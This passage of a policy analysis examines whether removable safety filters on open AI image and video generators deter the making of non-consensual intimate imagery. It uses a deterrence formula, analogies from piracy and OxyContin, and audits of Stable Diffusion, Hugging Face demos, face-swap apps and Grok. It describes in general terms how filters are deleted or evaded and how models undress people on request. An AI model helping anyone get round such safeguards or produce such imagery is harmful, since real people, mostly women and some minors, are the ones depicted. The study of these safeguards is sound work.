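It is doubtful that many misusers are casual where a difficult installation, like the deepfake project's, has already put off the least patient. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a former partner out of spite may also be willing to spend an evening getting it. However, Kamachee and colleagues point out that a substantial fraction of the people who make NCII with AI are teenagers. A teenager acting on impulse is a plausible casual misuser, though some teenagers are persistent and good with computers.

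A filter that catches 90% of attempts may stop far fewer than 90% of misusers, because a blocked person can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. With real filters, though, the outcomes of repeated attempts tend to be related, so a person whose first attempts fail may keep failing.

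Kamachee and colleagues reject the usual objection to the claim about the easiest route, that one developer's filter leaves every other program as easy to use as before. They call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that although determined people can still find pirated films, making those films harder to find moves casual users to legal ones. They also think the first widely available tools shape what users expect and what later developers build, so a major developer's safeguards can influence other projects.

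Finally, a restriction can reduce the number of misusers without reducing harm if the people it drives elsewhere do more damage there. One leader of the deepfake project had a similar fear.

### A simple model

A short formula shows how these premises interact:

Remaining misuse = *N* × [1 − *d* × *F*(*c*)]

*N* is the number of would-be misusers, and *d* is the share of their attempts that the restriction catches. *c* is the effort needed for the easiest way round the restriction, and *F*(*c*) is the share of people who give up when that much effort is needed. For simplicity, the formula counts one attempt per misuser. If people could try repeatedly, *d* would have to be the share who are still blocked after as many tries as they are willing to make.

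In a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a program and its filter catches 900 of them. Suppose also that 70% of those caught give up if bypassing the filter takes two hours, and none give up if it takes five minutes. If the only bypass takes two hours, 630 people give up and 270 get past the filter. With the 100 people the filter missed, that leaves 370 misusers. If people can get an unrestricted copy in five minutes, all 1,000 remain.

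| Share caught | Cheapest way round | Share who give up | Misusers who remain |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | Two hours | 70% | 370 |
| 100% | Two hours | 70% | 300 |
| 90% | Five minutes | 0% | 1,000 |
| 100% | Five minutes | 0% | 1,000 |

A perfect detector prevents only 70 more misuses when bypassing the restriction takes two hours, and no more when it takes five minutes. The developer gains much more by closing the five-minute route, which is to use an unrestricted copy, but that copy usually belongs to somebody else.

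Because *c* is the effort required by the easiest route, making one route harder helps only until another becomes the easiest. Suppose removing a filter takes two hours and learning to use a rival program takes three. If the developer makes removal take 40 hours, *c* rises only from two hours to three, because people can use the rival program instead. A coding agent that removes the filter in five minutes would lower *c* to five minutes, however long the work would take a person.

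The formula also applies the quickest route to everyone, including people who don't know about it. If only half of the 1,000 people know about the five-minute copy, and the others would need two hours to get round the filter, 685 misusers remain. An unrestricted copy that few people have heard of therefore weakens a filter but doesn't make it useless.

### Displacement

Displacement is a blocked user's move to another tool or to another copy of the same tool. Economists who study drug policy have a more developed account of it. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) distinguishes two responses to a cut in the supply of a drug. Producers can replace the lost supply, as methamphetamine makers did by switching to unregulated ingredients when governments restricted some of the ones they used. Consumers can switch to another drug, and how many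 do so depends on how well it replaces the first and how easily they can get it.

With software, a volunteer can replace the missing supply by publishing an unfiltered fork, and a user can switch products by moving to a rival program. In the formula, both count as ways around the restriction if the person ends up doing the same thing.

People who give up that misuse may turn to another harmful activity. Suppose that in the two-hour example, half of the 630 people who gave up switched to a form of abuse that did twice as much harm per person. Those 315 people would do as much harm as all 630 would have done through the original misuse, so the restriction would not reduce total harm. In general, a restriction reduces total harm if the share of these people who switch, multiplied by the relative harm of what they switch to, is less than one.

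### Search engines and pirated films

Piracy is a useful comparison because the unrestricted copies remain available and only the effort of finding them changes. Kamachee and colleagues cite a rise of 11–14% in legal sales after pirate links were removed from search results. The Hudson Institute memo they cite gives only one figure, "more than 14 percent", for e-books. That figure comes from Reimers (2016), *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, which compared sales changes for titles that gained protection from piracy with those for titles that didn't. Companies protected the books by finding unauthorised copies online and having them taken down, which goes beyond changing search results. Reimers attributes most of the increase to preventing casual infringement.

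A controlled experiment found weaker evidence of an effect on sales. In *Internet “piracy” and book sales*, Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2024) paired similar titles from Polish publishers and randomly chose half of them for protection. For a year, an agency sent removal notices for pirated copies of those books and counted copies of the others without sending notices. Research assistants found fewer copies of the protected books, took longer to find them, and often ended up on obscure and riskier sites. Sales of the protected books were about 5% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers combined their data with the results of earlier studies, their estimate rose to about 9%.

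Neither sales figure measures the share of pirates who give up, because some may stop without buying anything, and a small percentage of sales can represent a large or small share of pirates. Sivan, Smith and Telang came closer in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?* They asked people to choose a film they wanted to see, gave them a $20 card and had them look for the film with a specially built search engine. Some saw ordinary results. Others saw results with no pirate links on the first page and legal links at the top of every page.

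In the first experiment, 12 of 60 people (20%) got a pirated copy when they saw ordinary search results, compared with 4 of 71 (about 6%) when researchers moved the pirate links off the first page. Piracy fell by about 72%, even though the links were still on later pages. In a second experiment with college-aged people, piracy fell from 38% to 8% after the same change, and to about 24% when the researchers changed only the top three results on the first page. In both experiments, more friction meant less piracy, as the formula assumes.

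Even among people in the first experiment whose first search suggested they wanted a pirated copy, 15 of 17 bought the film when pirate links were harder to find, compared with 4 of 12 who saw ordinary results. These numbers are small, and the $20 card made buying easy, although a later version that paid people only $1.50 gave consistent results. The research programme also received gifts from the film industry's trade association, which Sivan and colleagues say had no control over the work. The researchers couldn't tell whether people gave up on piracy because of the extra effort or because the new order of results made it seem less acceptable.

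### One blocked site or fifty-three

If people take the easiest route they know, closing it should have little effect while others are almost as easy. Website blocking in Britain tested this. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied court orders that made internet providers block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The pirated films stayed online, and users could still reach a blocked site through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

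Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely used them. If the blocks had an effect, the heavy users should have changed their behaviour more. After the Pirate Bay block, the heavy users turned to other pirate sites and VPNs, and their use of legal sites didn't increase. After the block on 53 sites, piracy fell, and the affected users' visits to paid legal sites rose by 7–12%. The 2013 block also increased legal viewing, although VPN use rose too.

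Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of switching sites. Someone who has lost one site probably knows another, but someone who has lost dozens may have to find an unfamiliar site, work out how to use it and risk downloading malicious software. The researchers also suggest that blocking many sites may convince people that the authorities are serious about piracy.

A filter in one image generator is more like the block of the Pirate Bay alone than the later blocks, which covered many sites at once. The piracy evidence therefore supports Kamachee and colleagues most strongly when many developers and hosting sites act together. It gives less reason to expect a single developer's filter to reduce misuse, unless that developer's program is much easier to use than its rivals.

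Such effects may not last. Advanced Television's *Study* (2020) notes that the British research followed users for only three months after each round of blocking. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Michael D. Smith*, Smith (2020) told the US Senate that music sales rose by 36% in the six months after Sweden passed a law making it easier to take pirates to court, then fell back to their earlier level once people saw that enforcement was lax. A filter could similarly lose its effect as word of an unrestricted copy spreads.

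Film piracy is an imperfect comparison for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) because no legal product can replace what the misuser wants. Someone who gives up on pirating a film can buy it legally, often within minutes, whereas someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate who hasn't agreed to it has no legal alternative, and so may be less willing to give up. But someone who makes NCII may be acting on a passing impulse, and a delay could be enough for it to fade. The piracy studies can't show which effect is larger.

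### Child-resistant medicine bottles

Child-resistant packaging is a removable restriction, since any adult who can work the cap can take it off. The United States has required it for many medicines since the 1970s. Fewer young children have died from swallowing medicines since then, although other precautions, such as poison control centres, also spread in that time.

A child-resistant cap works because the people it should stop are less able to open it than the people it should let through. A toddler can't look up how to open the bottle or ask another toddler for an open one. Toddlers also aren't looking for poison, so one who can't open the bottle usually turns to something harmless. People who misuse software, however, know what they want and can download someone else's way around a restriction.

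The packaging comparison fits accidental exposure much better. A filter can keep a child who shares a family computer from generating explicit pictures by mistake, even though a parent could switch it off. But friction can also lead people to remove the protection. An adult with arthritis may struggle with the cap on a medicine bottle and leave it off, so the bottle no longer protects a visiting grandchild. Similarly, honest users who remove an annoying filter from a shared computer leave children who use it unprotected.

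### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People could misuse the original pill by crushing it to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies. As with a soft restriction, some people found ways round the new pill's protections, but Alpert and colleagues note that the time this took may have deterred most users.

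Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014 in a national survey. Over the same period, heroin deaths in the United States rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. To find out whether the new pill had contributed, Alpert and colleagues compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in both groups before 2010, then rose more in the states with more misuse. They estimate that the new pill caused as much as 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths up to 2013, but found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

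An earlier survey, which Alpert and colleagues cite, asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded. A third said they had replaced the drug with others, and 70% of that third, or about 23% of everyone surveyed, had switched to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped misusing drugs. Heroin is dangerous enough for even this fairly small share of people switching to it to cancel out the benefit.

Other researchers dispute how much of the increase came from the new pill. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence as mixed and mentions research that places the start of the switch to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also saw a slight rise from 2007, but they argue that it can't explain the sharp change in 2010. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* reports that tamper-resistant pills reduced snorting and injection, but that their benefit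 to the whole population remained heavily disputed.

The opioid case probably overstates how much displacement to expect with AI filters. Many people who switched to heroin were dependent on opioids and would have suffered withdrawal if they had stopped, while a person who can't make a picture suffers nothing comparable. Heroin was also much more dangerous than the pill it replaced, whereas a rival image generator may do about the same harm as the original.

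In another respect, the OxyContin case understates how easily people can get around a restriction in open software. Purdue could withdraw the old pill, and nobody else could make more of it. Alpert and colleagues chose the case partly because this isolates the behaviour of consumers. A developer of open software can't withdraw old copies. A misuser can often get the same program without the filter, while OxyContin users had to find a different drug.

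### Many misusers or a few

Making some misusers give up prevents more harm when the harm grows with the number of misusers. Each person who makes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can hurt someone whom nobody else would have targeted. If 630 of 1,000 misusers give up, many people are spared, even though the other 370 carry on.

The benefit is smaller if a few misusers make most of the pictures. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 misusers make half the pictures and never give up, while the other 900 behave as in the two-hour example. The filter then stops 567 people, which reduces the number of misusers by about 57% but the number of pictures by only about 32%. The number of pictures would fall even less if one of the prolific users ran a public website that made pictures for the people who had given up.

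Some harms need only one successful misuser. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for help with a biological weapon, but only five have the skill and patience to use the answer, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A filter that takes two hours to bypass might stop 630 of the others without changing this figure, because anyone prepared to work on a weapon for months will take the time to bypass it.

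For such harms, whether the most capable people give up matters more than what share of people do. To stop them, a restriction must take more money, expertise or time to overcome than they have. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might achieve this in some cases, because restoring it can be expensive, but a filter that anyone can delete is very unlikely to.

The two kinds of harm also need different measures of success. A fall in the number of people who make NCII is good evidence that a filter helps, but if fewer people ask about weapons, that is very weak evidence that the risk of an attack has fallen, because the people who stopped asking were probably the least dangerous.

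### What the restriction costs

The less someone wants something, the more friction discourages them, and honest users often want it less than misusers do. An art student whose life drawing triggers a filter may make a different picture, while someone with a grudge looks for a way round it. When an unrestricted copy takes five minutes to get, a filter may prevent no misuse and still stop honest users from making some of their pictures.

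The more closely a restriction targets misuse, the less it interferes with legitimate use. The new OxyContin pill was harder to crush, but patients who swallowed it whole still got pain relief. A nudity filter is much less precise because artists and misusers ask for some of the same things. Google refused to remove whole pirate sites from its search results because that could also censor legal material. It did move some sites down, and according to TorrentFreak (2016), it found that they lost an average of 89% of their traffic from its search engine.

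The people who ask for a restriction may not be the ones burdened by it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that copyright holders are quick to demand website blocking because the costs fall on service providers and internet users. A developer who adds a filter is in a similar position if users put up with the false alarms while the developer gets credit for acting responsibly.

A restriction can also make people feel safer than they are, as happened with the original OxyContin. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration at first believed that its slow release would make it less attractive to people who misused drugs, but the slow release depended on people taking the pill whole. The label falsely said that the drug had a lower potential for abuse, and Purdue made this claim central to its marketing.

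A removable filter could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose a company will release a powerful image model only if it has a filter, and the release raises the number of would-be misusers from 1,000 to 3,000. If the filter makes 63% of them give up, 1,110 remain, which is 110 more than without the release. A filter can therefore reduce misuse of a given model but increase misuse overall if it persuades a developer to release a model they would otherwise have withheld.

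Lastly, a filter may draw attention to what it forbids. Some users who get a black image or a warning may become curious enough to look for an unrestricted copy. But visible enforcement may also discourage people, as Danaher and colleagues suggest. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily a curious user can get an unrestricted copy. If it takes two hours, most will lose interest, but if it takes five minutes, the filter may lead to misuse by people who had never thought of it.

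## What image and video generators show

Film piracy and painkillers offer only indirect evidence about AI filters. Kamachee and colleagues published the main study of the AI tools themselves in December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. They examined which open-weight models people use to make sexual pictures and videos, and whether the decisions of developers and hosting sites affect misuse.

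NCII is hard to count because searching for it raises legal and ethical problems and the people who make it tend to hide it. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results instead. For the ten popular families of open video models whose technical reports they also examined, they searched for each model's name on three general Reddit forums about AI pictures and videos, three for sexual ones, the model-sharing site CivitAI, and a site that archives CivitAI's models. They had looked at more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but they could not count results on the others.

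Each model's ratio is its share of the sexual results divided by its share of the ordinary results. A model with 20% of the sexual results and 10% of the ordinary results has a ratio of 2, which suggests that people use it disproportionately for sexual content.

These counts are rough. A Reddit post that complains about a model counts as much as one that shows a video made with it. Some of the search terms, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", are also ordinary words, so a picture of outer space could add to a video model's total. The study also treats sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII, although some of it shows invented people. Kamachee and colleagues looked for one likely source of error, cartoon pornography, and saw no sign that people used any of the ten models disproportionately for it. Pictures that people make at home and share privately don't appear in the counts.

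### Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x

After a beta test, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and the removable checker. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that these measures were not a substantial barrier to misuse. The company could not realistically enforce its terms against people who ran the model at home, the beta test reportedly did not look for NCII, and anyone who downloaded the program could easily disable the checker.

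Misuse of AI image generators grew quickly afterwards. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, although some concerned other forms of exploitation, such as grooming guides. The research company Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in September 2023.

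Such totals can't show how much misuse the checker prevented. Suppose 10,000 people made NCII with the program. The checker might have stopped nobody, or it might have stopped another 10,000 who gave up. Kamachee and colleagues judge the checker by how easy it was to disable. That is a good reason to expect little from it, but they did not measure how many people it deterred.

Stability AI took a different approach with version 2.0 in November 2022, when it filtered adult content out of the training data. Kamachee and colleagues compared the two generations on CivitAI. They searched for pictures using three words for nudity or sexual content, and they counted variants, the altered copies of a model that users share. The number of other variants in this table follows from their figures:

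| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | 1.x divided by 2.x |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hits for sexual pictures | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 1,401 |
| Sexual variants | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Other variants | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 81 |
| Sexual variants per other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.45 |

One of the picture searches for version 1.x reached CivitAI's display limit of 100,000 results, so the true number of hits is higher. But a picture that matched two search words may have counted twice.

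### Correcting for popularity

Most of the gap in sexual variants reflects the fact that people used version 1.x more for everything. It had about 81 times as many ordinary variants as version 2.x, and the gap in sexual variants is this number multiplied by the difference in the ratios:

199 ≈ 81 × 2.45

After correction for popularity, about 33% of the variants of version 1.x were sexual, compared with about 17% for version 2.x.

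The same correction isn't possible for the pictures, because Kamachee and colleagues do not give the number of ordinary pictures for each version. If that number also differed by a factor of 81, the gap in sexual pictures would shrink from a factor of 1,401 to about 17.

The correction may also be too large. Some Reddit users wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't make sexual content. If some of those people would have made ordinary variants too, the filtering caused part of the gap in popularity, and dividing by 81 removes that part of its effect from the estimate. If the other changes between the versions affected sexual and ordinary uses equally, the counts show only that the filtering reduced the number of sexual variants by a factor of between 2.45 and 199.

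Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the user's description, and users complained that the new version was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. People who wanted pictures in a particular painter's style therefore had a reason unrelated to nudity to stay with version 1.x. Version 1.x had also been released three months earlier. By September 2022, people could use add-on software to teach it a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs. As volunteers built more tools and variants for version 1.x, newcomers had more reason to choose it.

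The low counts for version 2.x are good evidence that filtering the data made that version less useful for misuse, but much weaker evidence that anybody gave up on misuse, because disappointed users could go back to version 1.x.

The comparison provides very little evidence about removable code. The people who posted sexual pictures made with version 1.x had all got past the checker or used a copy without it, and the counts leave out anyone it stopped. Measuring the checker's effect would require comparing version 1.x with an otherwise identical program that never had one. The evidence therefore supports filtering the training data more than adding a filter that users can delete.

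### Wan 2.x and the other video models

In the counts for video, the most prominent model is Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had a larger share of the sexual results than of the ordinary ones on all three measures:

| | Wan's share of ordinary results | Wan's share of sexual results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reddit search hits | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| Model search hits on CivitAI and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% |
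| Videos on CivitAI | 90.6% | 94.1% |

Wan dominates both sexual and ordinary video on CivitAI, with a slightly larger share of the sexual video. The difference between its two shares is larger on Reddit, but Stable Video Diffusion, an older model, had 45.5% of the sexual results there, more than Wan. Kamachee and colleagues list two more models, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video, as disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence for this is weak, since each exceeded a ratio of 1 on only one of the three measures. LTX-Video had 10.9% of the ordinary Reddit results and less than 0.5% of the sexual ones.

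Wan casts doubt on whether filtering training data prevents misuse. Alibaba reported scoring all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtering out what was inappropriate, but it published no details and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them. They conclude that the filtering does not appear to have been a strong safeguard.

Alibaba's filter may have let a lot of sexual material through, or it may have worked fairly well until volunteers trained the model on what was missing. The second explanation is plausible because CivitAI hosts thousands of small add-ons that make video models better at sexual content. The search counts can't separate the two explanations because they combine each original model with all its altered versions.

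The available alternatives may also explain why people adapted Wan but largely abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.0. Anyone who disliked version 2.0 could go back to version 1.x, which already made the pictures they wanted. If no other open video model was as good as Wan, volunteers had more reason to add the missing ability. If this explanation is right, filtering the training data protects a model best when people don't think the model is worth altering, which is less likely if it is very good.

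### What the developers disclose

Researchers could learn more from these differences if developers described their safeguards. Besides the lack of information about tampering and testing, Kamachee and colleagues found that only four of the ten technical reports mentioned filtering the training data, each in less than a paragraph. None mentioned a staged release, in which the developer offers limited access first and watches for misuse before publishing the weights. Five of the licences mentioned NCII. The researchers found nothing on any of these subjects for two of the ten families, LTX-Video and SeedVR2.

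The researchers also wrote to all ten developers. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had filtered some sexual data and tested the model's abilities. The researchers read only the reports available in English, so they may have missed information that developers published in other languages.

Cosmos, a model family from the chip company Nvidia, had 6% of the ordinary Reddit results but only 0.08% of the sexual ones. Its developers reported more about safeguards than any of the others, but safeguards may not explain the gap. Nvidia built Cosmos for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, so people who want sexual videos had little reason to try it. Its name is also one of the ordinary words that could inflate the count of harmless results. On CivitAI and the archive, its shares of ordinary and sexual results were nearly equal, at 3.7% and 3.0%.

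### Image editors that run in a browser

Running Wan or Stable Diffusion at home takes a suitable computer and some patience. Hugging Face also hosts 1.5 million Spaces, free demos that anyone can use in a browser. These run on a server, so visitors can't easily remove a filter. Users of Spaces include people who would never install a program, and those people are the most likely to be casual misusers.

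In their July 2026 audit for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin checked whether the demos have such filters. On June 25, they collected the most-liked demos for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to examine the code of those that produce pictures or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3% (about 15) showed any sign of checking their outputs, and none checked the user's request or photograph.

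Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that a language model can misread code. A demo without a filter might also be harmless if its model can't make sexual pictures or refuses to. They therefore tested the nine models behind Hugging Face's highest-ranked image-editing demos. They gave each model a computer-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked it once to undress her, without trying to trick it. Seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

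Bouchaud and Semenzin then set up their own image-editing demos to find out what people ask for. The demos never produced a picture. They showed a generic error message and recorded the text and any photograph each visitor sent. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another language model, Gemma 4, sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and the rest were for ordinary edits such as removing a background. Among the sexual requests, 83% (about 655 in a week) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, concerned a minor.

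Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their demos as sexual. But it could be too high for image editors in general. Visitors who received an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and someone who wants to undress a classmate may be more persistent than someone who wants to remove a background. People looking for an undressing tool may also try every new demo, while people with ordinary photographs to edit stay with a program they know. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they couldn't tell how many people made the requests. They also couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people.

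Even if the true share is much lower, the audit supports the premise that many would-be misusers look for an easy method, since these visitors chose a free tool that needs no skill. It can't measure how many of them a filter would deter, because almost none of the demos had one.

### Hugging Face's objections

Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the person shown. According to the Joint Economic Committee, the company responded to the audit through the magazine WIRED. It acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem, but said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

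This objection has some merit, because a single filter would have to work with every demo's code, which its author can change at any time.

However, Hugging Face could test the demos without checking every request. In an August 5 update to the audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin reported that AI Forensics had run a prototype of this test on Hugging Face's demos, and concluded that automatic detection is technically feasible. Hugging Face could require creators to add a filter to any demo that fails. Testing would miss a demo whose behavior changes afterwards.

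Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, who wrote the Joint Economic Committee's letter, asked the company whether it had ever tried to filter requests or outputs and what had prevented it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission and two national authorities.

### Face-swapping apps

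Phone apps are another easy route to NCII, and users can seldom alter this software either. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, audited apps that put one person's face on another's body. They found 420 by searching for "face swap" in Apple's and Google's app stores. They could test only 155, because many of the others had no suitable face-swapping feature, had disappeared from the store or didn't work.

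The researchers tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body in each app. They used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, which covered men and women with light and dark skin. They classed an app as unsafe if it completed all four swaps and as safe if it refused all four.

| | Apple | Google | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Partly safe | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
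| Safe | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned undressing people, so a store that removes only apps advertised for that purpose would miss all 109. Some apps displayed a warning against uploading explicit pictures but completed the swap anyway. The warnings might still have discouraged an ordinary user, but the test could not measure this because the researchers had already decided to go ahead.

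The 16 partly safe apps had some kind of filter that worked unevenly. In half of them, it failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. Such a filter gives people with dark skin less protection, and a developer who tests it only on pictures of light-skinned people would miss the failure.

Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain the difference between Apple and Google. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to block certain material, while Apple had no specific rule about this. The difference is statistically significant, but the two stores have different apps and developers, so the rule may not be the cause.

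They also found no significant relationship between the apps' safety and their popularity, measured by the number of ratings in Apple's store and the number of installations in Google's. This is only slight evidence against the fear that users will abandon any program with a filter, since most people who install a face-swapping app probably never try to put a face on a nude body and so wouldn't notice a filter. The most popular app in the study, with more than 100 million installations on Android, blocked three of the four swaps.

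These developers could have added filters that most users could not remove, and 30 of them did. The argument that anyone can delete a filter therefore can't explain why 109 others had none. The reason may have been cost, indifference or a wish to attract people who would misuse the software, but the audit does not show which.

### CivitAI's ban and the re-uploaded models

CivitAI's ban on models of real people in May 2025 is the best-documented case of displacement among these tools. The site acted after new regulations and pressure from its payment processors. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt had studied downloadable model variants on CivitAI and Hugging Face that people could use to make deepfakes in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). The Oxford Internet Institute announced in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* that the ban would remove from CivitAI all 35,000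 of the study's deepfake models.

Users copied more than 5,000 banned models to Hugging Face, most of which recreated female celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media drew attention to them. Hugging Face removed some when Transformer sent it a list of addresses, but left others up and did not ban the users who had uploaded the most.

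If the 5,000 models were all among the 35,000, about 14% of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face. The true share may differ, because the two counts come from separate investigations and people may have put copies elsewhere. If the copies on Hugging Face included the most popular models, they could meet much more than 14% of the demand.

A few accounts had uploaded much of the material, and a public search tool made it easy to find. A handful of volunteers could therefore restore the supply for everyone else, as the argument about shared copies in open software would predict. But the ban did not cause every upload that Transformer found. One model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months by late July, so someone must have uploaded it before CivitAI changed its rules in May.

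The number of re-uploaded models doesn't indicate how many of CivitAI's users followed them. The ban could have reduced misuse considerably if most people never learned where the copies were, and 404 Media described it as a major blow to the people who make such pornography. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare downloads of the same models before the ban and after the move.

The ban also covered a shrinking part of the problem. A model of a real person helps someone make many pictures of a celebrity, but an image editor needs only one photograph and no special model. Someone who wanted a fake nude of a neighbour would probably not have found a suitable model on CivitAI even before the ban. In AI Forensics' experiment a year later, very few of the requests concerned public figures.

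### Grok

Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, shows that keeping a model on a company's own servers doesn't by itself prevent misuse. Kamachee and colleagues describe Grok's video generator as unusual among the leading closed systems because xAI deliberately allowed it to make sexual videos. In their Reddit sample, collected in November 2025, Grok accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results, but an even larger share of the ordinary ones.

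In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would undress women in photographs posted there. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that, at the peak in January 2026, it produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Daffalla and colleagues cite a lower estimate of 6,700 an hour, and add that the function later went behind a paywall.

Like OpenAI with DALL-E 2, xAI could impose filters that users can't delete, but at first it made little use of that power.

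The Grok case is also some of the best evidence that convenience affects misuse. Open tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, so anyone determined to make such a picture could already do it. Grok worked inside a social network, on photographs already posted there, and needed only a short request. If everyone who wanted such pictures had already been making them, Grok should have changed which tool they used without greatly increasing the number of pictures.

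The surge may have other causes. Some users may have joined in because the scandal was in the news, or because Grok let them humiliate a woman in public, which a program run at home does not do. Some may also have switched from other tools, in which case the hourly figures overstate the increase in misuse. Comparing the numbers just before and after the paywall would better show the effect of friction, provided the comparison also tracked how many users moved to other tools.

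### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same tool with and without a removable filter. A direct experiment would give two similar groups the same image generator, remove the filter from one group's copies, and count how many people in each group made NCII. No responsible researcher would run it, because they would be giving people a tool for abuse and waiting to see whether they harmed anyone with it. They would also need to monitor what participants do on their own computers.

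A less harmful approach would be to wait until a popular program adds or drops a filter, then compare the change in its misuse with that of a similar program that stayed the same. Stable Diffusion 2.0 isn't a suitable case because the model itself changed, and nobody has published the figures needed for this comparison for the face-swapping program roop.

A third design, based on AI Forensics' own demos, would produce no pictures. Half of the visitors who asked to undress somebody would see the generic error, and the other half would see a message that the demo does not allow such requests. The researchers would then count how many in each group tried again. If the 655 requests in the original week had each come from a different person, a week would be enough to detect a drop from 50% to 40% in the share who tried again.

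This experiment would need a temporary way to recognise returning visitors, which AI Forensics chose not to use. Some visitors who left after a refusal would go straight to another demo. The experiment would also measure only how people react to a refusal on somebody else's server, not how many people with the program on their own computer would remove its filter.

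## What licences, hosting sites and laws add

Licences and laws can discourage users from deleting a filter, though they don't make it harder to delete. If a licence requires users to keep the filter, deleting it is a breach. If the law forbids what the filter blocks, deleting it can help show that a user acted on purpose, since the deletion is rarely accidental. Such rules can also give hosting sites a reason to take down copies without the filter. The risk to users depends on how likely anyone is to find out.

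A court could conclude nothing about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) from Ventura's deletion of his filter, because the filter blocked harmless pictures. If someone who had made NCII had removed a filter that rarely blocked harmless pictures, the removal would be stronger evidence of intent.

### Use restrictions and filter requirements

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion under an OpenRAIL licence, which lets people use, change and share the model but forbids certain uses. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence doesn't require anyone to keep the safety checker, so a user who deletes it doesn't break the licence unless they use the model for a forbidden purpose.

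In November 2025 Black Forest Labs, a German company whose founders include several of Stable Diffusion's original researchers, published the weights of an image model called FLUX.2 [dev]. The model's non-commercial licence requires users either to run content filters or to review the output for unlawful material before sharing it. Users may choose their own filter, so Ventura could have replaced a faulty one with a better one. But a user who removes the filter and shares pictures without reviewing them breaches the licence, even if every picture is harmless.

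A filter requirement is easier to check than a use restriction. The developer can test a public website by sending it a request that a filter should block, whereas proving that somebody made a forbidden picture requires finding the picture and tracing it to its maker. Black Forest Labs has said that it may contact known deployers at random to confirm that they have filters or a review process. It can contact a business that runs a website, but it doesn't know who runs the model at home. People at home can also claim that they comply by looking at each picture before sharing it.

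Developers whose programs send back no reports, such as Stability AI, have little chance of enforcing their terms against home users. No developer appears to have sued anyone for deleting a filter or for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in breach of an AI licence.

A licence may be more useful against people who publish altered copies, because the developer can tell a hosting site that a copy breaks the licence and ask for its removal. This request is strongest if copyright protects the weights, since a contract alone binds only the people who accepted it. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

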